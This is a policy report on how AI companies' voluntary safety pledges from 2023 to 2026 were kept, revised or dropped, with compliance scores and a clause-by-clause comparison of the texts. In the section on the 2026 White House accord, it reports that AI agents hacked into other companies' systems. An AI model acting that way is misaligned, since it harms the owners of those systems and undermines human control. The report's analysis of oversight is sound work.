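# Why renewed AI safety pledges rarely explain what made earlier pledges lapse

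## What counts as a pledge, a lapse and an explanation

An AI safety pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise a company makes about its future conduct without being legally required to. Most of the important ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these companies have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, let outsiders examine their work and, in some cases, hold a model back until its safeguards were ready. In the United States, such promises cover much of what legislation covers in other industries. Six companies signed a new pledge at the White House in September 2026. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures.

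Companies have missed, weakened or replaced many of their earlier promises. The complaint is that they then make new ones without explaining what happened to the old ones. This is hard to check without first deciding what counts as a promise, when a promise has ended, and how much a company must disclose for its account to count as an explanation.

### Two kinds of pledge

In a joint pledge, several companies accept the same text, usually because a government has asked them to. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in July 2023, and eight more companies made commitments that September. According to the White House, the companies' commitments included "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release".

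A frontier safety framework is one company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opens with the central promise that Anthropic will not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it has measures that keep the risk acceptably low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

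No single signatory can amend a joint pledge, and nobody is responsible for maintaining it. A company writes and interprets its own framework and can change it at will. Anthropic, for example, had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026.

Some announcements are borderline cases. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British foundation that hosts policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened in September. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), participants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contributed to the principles. A company can contribute to principles without promising to follow them, so they count as a pledge only for a company that makes that promise.

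Conduct is not a pledge either. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause does not commit Anthropic to any later action unless it also promises when it will pause again. It also applies only to release. That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive called a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. The essay does record a pledge that belongs to no framework or accord, Anthropic's promise to take in "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. That is a form of external review, in which people outside a company examine its safety claims and can see evidence the public cannot.

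### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

The RSP dates follow Anthropic's list of versions and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The July 2024 entry refers to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The August 2026 entry refers to a meeting that Nolan described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

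| Date | Pledge or event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Second round: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic: RSP 1.0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
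| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit: Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| 26 July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments: Apple |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic: RSP 2.0 |
| 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Anthropic: RSP 2.1 and 2.2 |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi: frontier AI commitments |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic: RSP 3.0 |
| 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | Anthropic: RSP 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 |
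| 4 August 2026 | White House voluntary framework for frontier models |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord of 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: pause in general release of new advanced models |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles |

President Trump published the 29 September accord as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

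### How an if-then commitment works

The RSP was based on the if-then commitment, a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified level of capability, and to delay if the safeguards are not ready. That level is called the capability threshold. Anthropic tied its duties to capabilities instead of dates because nobody in 2023 could predict which dangerous capabilities models would acquire, or when.

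The company's rule on chemical and biological weapons, for example, covers models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make such a weapon. As a new model nears that level, staff test what it can do. If it falls clearly short, the company can release it under its ordinary safeguards, which the RSP labels AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. If it reaches the threshold, the company can release it only once the stricter ASL-3 safeguards are in place. These include classifiers, which are filters that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They also include limits on access and protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief could copy to run the model without any filter.

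The real tests were less conclusive. Anthropic (2026) recounted, when announcing version 3.0 of the policy, that its models came to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. It could then no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In such cases it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. Because the cost proved reasonable, the episode is little evidence of how a company would handle the expensive last step, in which it keeps a finished model unreleased while competitors sell theirs.

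An if-then commitment can fail without anyone openly breaking it. The company that owes the safeguards also judges whether its model has reached the threshold, and it has an incentive to find that the model has not, because reaching it may bring heavy costs or a halt. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the reasons Anthropic gave for revising its policy. A commitment may also leave the required safeguards unspecified. Anthropic largely did this for ASL-4 and above, hoping to define them once it knew more. A framework may also contain an escape clause, which lets the company relax a promise in stated circumstances, usually when a competitor has not made or kept a similar one. Until a model comes close to the threshold, outsiders have little means of telling whether a commitment is firm.

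### How pledges lapse

A pledge lapses when it stops having effect, whether the company failed to meet it, rewrote it, replaced it or dropped it. The term doesn't imply that the company was right or wrong.

A missed deadline is the easiest lapse to establish. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters. The goal was to at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. If it had announced nothing by January, anyone could have pointed to the missed date.

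The eight commitments that the White House published in September 2023 have no deadlines. They are ongoing duties, such as reporting publicly on an AI system's capabilities and limitations. A company that releases a system with no report has not met that duty. If it publishes a thin report, people can disagree about how much detail would have been enough. The public has almost no way to tell whether a company is performing other duties, such as protecting unreleased model weights from insiders.

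Sometimes a company changes one clause of a document but keeps the name and most of the text. In version 1 of the RSP, the escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from version 2 it applied whenever another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers can catch such a change if the company publishes a redline (a copy that marks every alteration), as Anthropic does for recent versions, or if someone has kept the old file.

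A pledge is harder to trace when a new text replaces it. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord of 2026, all but xAI had also signed in 2023. Both texts provide for outside examination of AI systems but divide up the subject differently, so readers have to guess which of its 2023 promises a signatory still considers in force unless it tells them.

A pledge can also disappear after a change of government or management, with no event to mark its end. The September 2023 commitments are now on an archived page under a notice that the material is "frozen in time". The page could be archived without any company withdrawing. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still said that frontier developers had "already adopted White House voluntary commitments". If this meant the 2023 commitments, OpenAI was citing them as a credential well after the administration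 that brokered them had left office.

### Lapse or legitimate update

Companies have good reasons to revise a safety policy. When Anthropic wrote the RSP, language models were essentially chat programs, but they now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. The company says it always planned the policy as a "living document" that could change as models became more capable. Some changes are plainly harmless. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic removed the goal on testing its filters from its list because it had met that goal, and it kept the old wording in a public archive.

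The word "living" does not distinguish corrections from retreats. On a strict reading, a company that reserves the right to change a promise can never break it by changing it, but employees, customers and legislators may have relied on the earlier version. The best-known dispute concerns Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision but came to accept it. They argue that the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional, and that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not follow in practice. They also report critics' complaint that Anthropic let people go on believing the commitment was binding. These points are compatible, because the text could have allowed the change even if the public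 had reason to expect the commitment to hold.

Changes to thresholds are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. A developer that moves a threshold as its models approach it may have learned to measure the danger better, or may be postponing an obligation that was about to take effect. A redline shows how the wording changed but not which explanation is correct.

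Whether a pledge has lapsed is a separate question from whether the company is to blame. A pledge has lapsed if the company no longer promises a protection that an outside reader could have relied on, even if it had good reasons and announced the change openly. If the company still promises the protection in new words, or has already delivered it, the change is an update. By this rule, the commitment to pause lapsed in February 2026, but the ASL-3 protections did not, because Anthropic still promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

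### Four questions for a renewed pledge

When a company makes a new pledge on a subject that an earlier one covered, four questions help to judge how well it has accounted for the earlier pledge. They are a reading aid for this report, not an established measure.

1. Do the signatories mention the earlier pledge?
2. Do they state what they did not do under it?
3. Do they name the cause?
4. Have they changed the design to meet that cause?

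A company gives a diagnosis when it answers both the second and third questions by stating, in or alongside the new pledge, what it left undone under the old one and why. A blog post or essay that the company publishes with the pledge counts, but a journalist's or critic's account does not. The four questions do not cover performance, which researchers have tried to score separately. A company could answer all four while promising less than before, or keep its new pledge without discussing its past.

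The first question is easy to satisfy. The White House mentioned the July 2023 commitments at the top of its September announcement, but it was adding signatories to a two-month-old pledge, so there was little to explain yet.

The second question is about particulars, which even a candid company may not fully supply. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote at length about what had gone wrong with its policy. It said that the thresholds had not produced the agreement about risk it had hoped for and that governments had moved slowly. These are unmet hopes more than duties the company failed to carry out, so strict and generous readers could score the answer differently. On the third question, Anthropic was specific. It blamed ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that it might be unable to meet alone.

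The fourth question depends on the third, because a remedy has to fit the cause of the lapse. If a pledge lapsed because nobody was checking, an outside auditor with real access would address the weakness better than a new list of principles, which would leave it in place. If it lapsed because competitors would not follow, an auditor would change little, and the company has to get its competitors to follow or decide what it will do without them. Anthropic chose mainly to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. This can be read as a remedy for the cause or as a weaker promise that accommodates it. Williams and Freund, who favour the revision on balance, still think Anthropic's own reasoning obliges it to push harder for regulation.

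## How often AI companies have kept their pledges

The best available estimate is that, as of 31 December 2024, AI companies could show they had kept about half of what they promised the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched the public documents of sixteen signatories and found evidence for 53% of the items on their list. Newer evidence runs to mid-2026 but covers narrower questions, such as whether a company has published a promised document. All of it predates the White House accord of 2026.

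The 53% figure measures the share of its promises that a company has publicly shown it kept. The share it actually kept could be higher, because a company may do the work without publishing anything, or lower, because outsiders can check little of what companies publish. The difference is small for some promises, but for others it is large enough to make a score nearly meaningless.

### Scoring the White House commitments

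The White House text contains eight commitments, on subjects ranging from testing to watermarks, and most are too broad to call simply kept or broken. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own words. The commitment on protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. A company's score is the share of the 30 indicators that its published documents show it has met.

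Scoring the sixteen companies took 480 judgements. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the evidence was limited to what each company chose to publish. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Because the two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements, a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

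OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. Wang and colleagues' final paper has a mean score of 53.3% in its results and 54% in its abstract, while the journal's web page still has 52%. The 53.3% figure is the safest to cite because it matches the paper's averages for each group of signatories.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Apple signed last, in July 2024. The first two groups both had more than fifteen months to publish something, so lack of time explains little of the gap between them. The researchers suggest that the first group's ordinary business practices fit the commitments better, and Inflection's score supports this. The other six July 2023 signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for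 frontier developers, and averaged 74.4%. Inflection, which did not belong to the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Being a leading developer of AI models probably matters more than signing early.

Scores also varied by subject. The highest mean, 92.2%, was for watermarks and other ways of marking AI-made audio and images, partly because companies with no audio or image models received the points automatically. The lowest mean, 17%, was for securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The results section of the final paper gives 22.9%, which cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7% the mean could not exceed 21%.) Companies averaged only 34.4% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which surprised the researchers because such rewards attract nobody unless the company advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned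 the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

An earlier, less formal check showed much the same pattern. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, there was more evidence of progress on testing, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information or reporting to the public.

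### When silence counts as failure

OpenAI's score shows how much depends on the treatment of missing evidence. The company met 25 of the 30 indicators, and 25 divided by 30 is 83.3%. The researchers found no adequate evidence on the other five:

- running a programme to detect insider threats
- reporting its models' limitations
- reporting the uses for which its models are appropriate
- empowering its trust and safety teams
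- supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI

The two items on reporting are promises to publish, so a missing or inadequate report breaks them. The other three concern work that a company could do without announcing it. If those three are treated as unknown, OpenAI's true total is between 25 and 28 out of 30, or 83% to 93%. Excluding them gives 25 out of 27, which is also 93%.

For a company that publishes little, the same change makes the score almost useless. Apple met four of the 30 indicators. Seven of the 30 concern public reporting, and Apple met at least one of those, so it failed at most six of them. For at least 20 of its 26 misses, then, it is unknown whether Apple kept the promise, and its true score could be anywhere from 13% to 80% or more. The 70-point gap between the best and worst companies might mostly reflect how much they publish.

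The figure for model weights is the most uncertain because all three of its indicators concern internal practices. A zero could mean that a company lacks a practice or that it hasn't disclosed it, so the true mean could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. The result is strong evidence that companies disclose little about how they protect their weights, but very weak evidence of how good that protection is. Companies can reasonably withhold details of their defences that would help a thief. But at least one company disclosed each of the three practices, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could probably reveal more without harming their security.

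They also acknowledge that the companies promised to publish proof only under the commitment on public reporting. They treat this as a flaw in the pledge, since the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did. They propose building disclosure into future pledges, for example by having each company report after six months on what it did under every commitment. Such a report could also show whether the pledge changed the company's behaviour, which the scores cannot show.

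The scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with the child-safety group Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer might have refused Meta the point.

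### Publishing a framework after Seoul

The promise companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check, because each signatory agreed to publish a frontier safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, gave the deadline as 10 February 2025 when it announced its own assessment.

Counts of compliance still differ, partly because the number of signatories changed. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The change log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials were still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

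The Midas Project published its results nine days after the deadline. It graded the original sixteen companies and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from about March 2025, covers all twenty signatories and records only whether a framework exists. Twelve companies had published one. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR listed two others separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. Meta and xAI, which had published only a draft, are among METR's twelve, but The Midas Project counted both among its ten failures. Evidently, a company could publish a framework that, on a stricter reading, left out part of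 what it had promised.

Compliance around the deadline was 6 out of 16 (38%) or 12 out of 20 (60%), depending on the test. Neither figure measures how much the pledge itself achieved, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, months before the summit. Companies that missed the deadline do not seem to have been prompted to publish frameworks once it passed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) still counted eight of the twenty companies without one, including all three Chinese signatories.

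*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They rated what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do.

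Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders can rarely tell whether they have kept those commitments. Seven of the twelve frameworks also got no marks for internal audit, so it is unclear whether anyone inside those companies checks. A company can therefore keep its Seoul promise by publishing a document that contains few promises anyone could show it had broken.

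### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

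The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. The experts then gave letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and some did not grade every domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

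| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

These grades are expert opinions of how safely a company behaves, and a company could earn a poor one without breaking any promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments, and the institute notes that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary pledges because they answer to regulators instead. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which does not measure whether it keeps its promises. Conversely, Anthropic led the safety frameworks domain even though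 one reviewer wrote that its retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The Future of Life Institute reports in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative. The finding is about changes to the promises, so it does not establish that any of the four companies reached a red line and carried on.

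The institute also updated part of the Seoul record. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul pledge, and five of those had published a framework by June 2026. The other two, Mistral and Z.ai (which METR lists as Zhipu AI), still had not, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

The institute surveyed companies on how far they had put their frameworks into practice. OpenAI reported that implementation was in progress, and Anthropic and Meta reported that they had substantially implemented theirs. The institute asked them to state what remained to be done, but the published answers contain no such list. Google DeepMind reported full implementation, but the institute's table of Seoul signatories lists the company's work as still in progress. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also could not assess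 how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

### What the scores leave out

Some promises can't be scored yet because no model has met the conditions that trigger them. All 30 of the White House indicators concern things a company can do at any time, such as running a bug bounty, but many of the promises in the safety frameworks are if-then commitments. At Seoul, for example, signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

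Outsiders may not find out when a model exceeds a company's risk threshold. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body if testing shows that a model exceeds its unacceptable-risk threshold. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share relevant information with governments if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The 53% figure for the White House commitments therefore covers mostly routine duties and leaves out the promises that would be hardest for a company to keep.

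Other promises raise the average because they are easy to keep. All sixteen companies earned a point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they already have a commercial reason to do. All sixteen earned another for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, although Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information about risks there. Without these two indicators and the four on watermarks, the mean falls from 53% to about 43%. Excluding the watermark indicators is a little harsh, since some companies did real work on watermarks, but the drop shows how much the average depends on which promises the White House included.

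A company can also comply with a loosely worded pledge without providing the protection people expected. The 2023 commitments call for testing before release, which most readers would take to mean before anyone uses the model widely. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An outside tester who found a serious problem then could still have protected the public, but much of OpenAI's staff would already have been using the model.

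A pledge is hardest to score when the company changes it before anyone measures compliance. Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The institute sent out its survey three days later, and the company reported that it had fully implemented the new version. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. Both statements can be true, and a scorer who compared the company's conduct only with its current framework would record full compliance and miss the lapse.

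Compliance is easier to measure for joint pledges than for company frameworks because the text of a joint pledge stays fixed. Companies revise their frameworks, so researchers would have to keep every version, list the promises in each one, and record whether the company kept, updated or dropped them. Stelling and colleagues examined some revisions and found commitments that appeared to have weakened without clear justification.

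## Pledges brokered by governments, 2023 to 2026

The text of a joint pledge stays fixed, so readers can compare it with the next one clause by clause. Governments brokered four such texts between July 2023 and September 2026, two in Washington, one in Seoul and one in New Delhi. A British foundation published a fifth, the Dumfries House Principles, in December 2026. Over that period, the promises about how companies should organise their own checks became more exact, while the promises about what they should show the public became fewer.

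### The White House commitments of 2023

The first seven companies accepted eight commitments: to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Some are worded more strongly than others. Companies "commit to" internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), but they only "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another, which a company could claim to be doing after a single meeting.

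Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful than the best on the market in July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Products already on sale were therefore exempt, but the flagship models of 2026 are all well above that threshold.

Under the 2023 text, companies also intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause contains no date or reference to a particular administration. Congress has passed no such law, so on a literal reading the 2023 promises still apply, including to the five companies that signed a different text with President Trump in 2026. A company could argue that European or state rules now cover enough of the same issues to have ended the commitments, because the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count.

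### Seoul and New Delhi

The British and South Korean governments brokered the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a framework by February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain which safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds, and describe what the company would do if a model crossed one, up to abandoning the model. Before the summit, only a few companies had made if-then commitments like these, each in its own policy. The signatories in Seoul made them jointly, although each company still chose its own thresholds.

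Other clauses give companies more discretion. Companies should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", and they must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company that involves no outsiders can meet the second requirement by saying so. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out their frameworks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Each company decides when these exceptions apply.

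The signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices". Its eight items repeat the White House commitments of 2023 almost word for word, without naming their source. The list extended the 2023 promises to companies outside the United States, such as Mistral in France and Naver in South Korea, and to xAI. All six companies that signed the White House accord of 2026 are Seoul signatories, though Nvidia joined only after the summit, so each had an earlier pledge on the same subjects to account for.

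The Seoul commitments let signatories change how they meet them, but signatories must then explain the change, "including their reasons, through public updates". A company that rewrites its framework without explaining the change publicly breaks the pledge, even if the new version is better. But the commitments set no standard for the reasons, so one vague sentence might be enough, and nobody is responsible for asking for them. The requirement also covers only a company's own approach, so it would not oblige anyone to explain why a joint pledge had fallen out of use.

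At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills, and to improve model testing across languages and cultures. Neither promise concerns catastrophic risk or replaces anything companies promised at Seoul.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A voluntary framework followed on 4 August, but the government kept the framework's rulebook private, as Nolan reported, so outsiders cannot hold companies to its terms. The accord that followed in September is short but public.

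### The White House accord of 2026

The accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed. The document has one page of terms and one page of signatures.

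As Mascellino describes them, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
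2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. Outsiders also examine whether a control works, and the board hears from both them and the people who run it. But the law determines who may audit a bank, and regulators can demand the findings. The published accounts of the accord include no rule on who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

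Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign the accord. Both signed in July 2023 and at Seoul, train their own models, and sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. Eleven of the sixteen companies that had made the earlier White House commitments did not sign. These eleven have not promised to hire an auditor, though their absence does not cancel their earlier promises. No company based outside the United States signed the accord, although several had signed at Seoul.

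The accord had no dates for its first nine weeks. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which may replace the board or add to it. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

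The task force met the six companies and agreed a timetable, which the White House published on 3 December. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.

| Commitment in the accord | Step agreed on 3 December | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
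| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Finish the audit | No date |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement on 2023, when companies accepted mostly open-ended duties. The most important gap is that the audit itself has no date. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, give it little to do for a year and still have met the deadline for hiring one. Companies are also due to hire the auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, and until a company has standards there is little to audit it against.

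The companies have to announce only the roadmap. A company may well publicise its choice of auditor to help its reputation, but if it says nothing in January, outsiders will not know whether it hired one. The board meeting is only an aim, so a company that tried to hold one and failed would have kept its word. LaCasse gives a firmer version in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, where the deadlines are "binding" and the committees themselves are due by the end of January. But LaCasse also reports that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing a date.

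### Three promises compared

The table tracks pledges on outside testing, internal safety controls and public reporting across the texts. It leaves out New Delhi, where companies made no pledges on these subjects. The entries for the Dumfries House Principles are based on the Ditchley Foundation's announcement and press reports.

| Promise | Text | Wording in brief | Date due | Who checks | Penalty |
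|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | White House, 2023 | Internal and external testing before release | Each major release | Nobody named | None |
| | Seoul, 2024 | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate"; explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | February 2025, in the framework | Nobody named | None |
| | Accord, 2026 | External auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date to finish | Board committee | None announced |
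| | Dumfries, 2026 | No specific promise reported | None | Nobody named | None |
| Internal safety controls | White House, 2023 | Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Ongoing | Nobody named | None |
| | Seoul, 2024 | Set risk thresholds and safeguards; do not develop or deploy if the safeguards fall short | February 2025, in the framework | The company | None |
| | Accord, 2026 | Monitor capabilities and alignment; prevent unintended hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Internal team, auditor, board committee | None announced |
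| | Dumfries, 2026 | AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", under human control | None | Nobody named | None |
| Public reporting | White House, 2023 | Report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Each significant release | Nobody named | None |
| | Seoul, 2024 | Publish a framework and be open about carrying it out, with exceptions | February 2025 for the framework | Nobody named | None |
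| | Accord, 2026 | No reporting on models; a public roadmap added in December | 31 December 2026 for the roadmap | Nobody named | None announced |
| | Dumfries, 2026 | Transparency as a general principle | None | Nobody named | None |

The 2023 promise was that outsiders would test the model by trying to make it do something dangerous. Under the accord, they instead assess the company's controls, mainly by checking that procedures exist and that staff follow them. Either method can miss problems the other would catch. Testing one model reveals little about how a company will handle its next one, and a company can do well in an audit even if its controls all address the wrong danger. Because the accord allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, a company could hire someone to do both jobs or only the narrower job of auditing.

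Public reporting has nearly disappeared from these pledges. In 2023 the companies promised a report with every significant release, and at Seoul they promised to publish a framework. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, they report only to their own boards. Safety could still gain, because a director may learn much more from such a report than the public ever learned from a model's release notes. But researchers who score companies from public documents, as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments, would have almost no documents to use.

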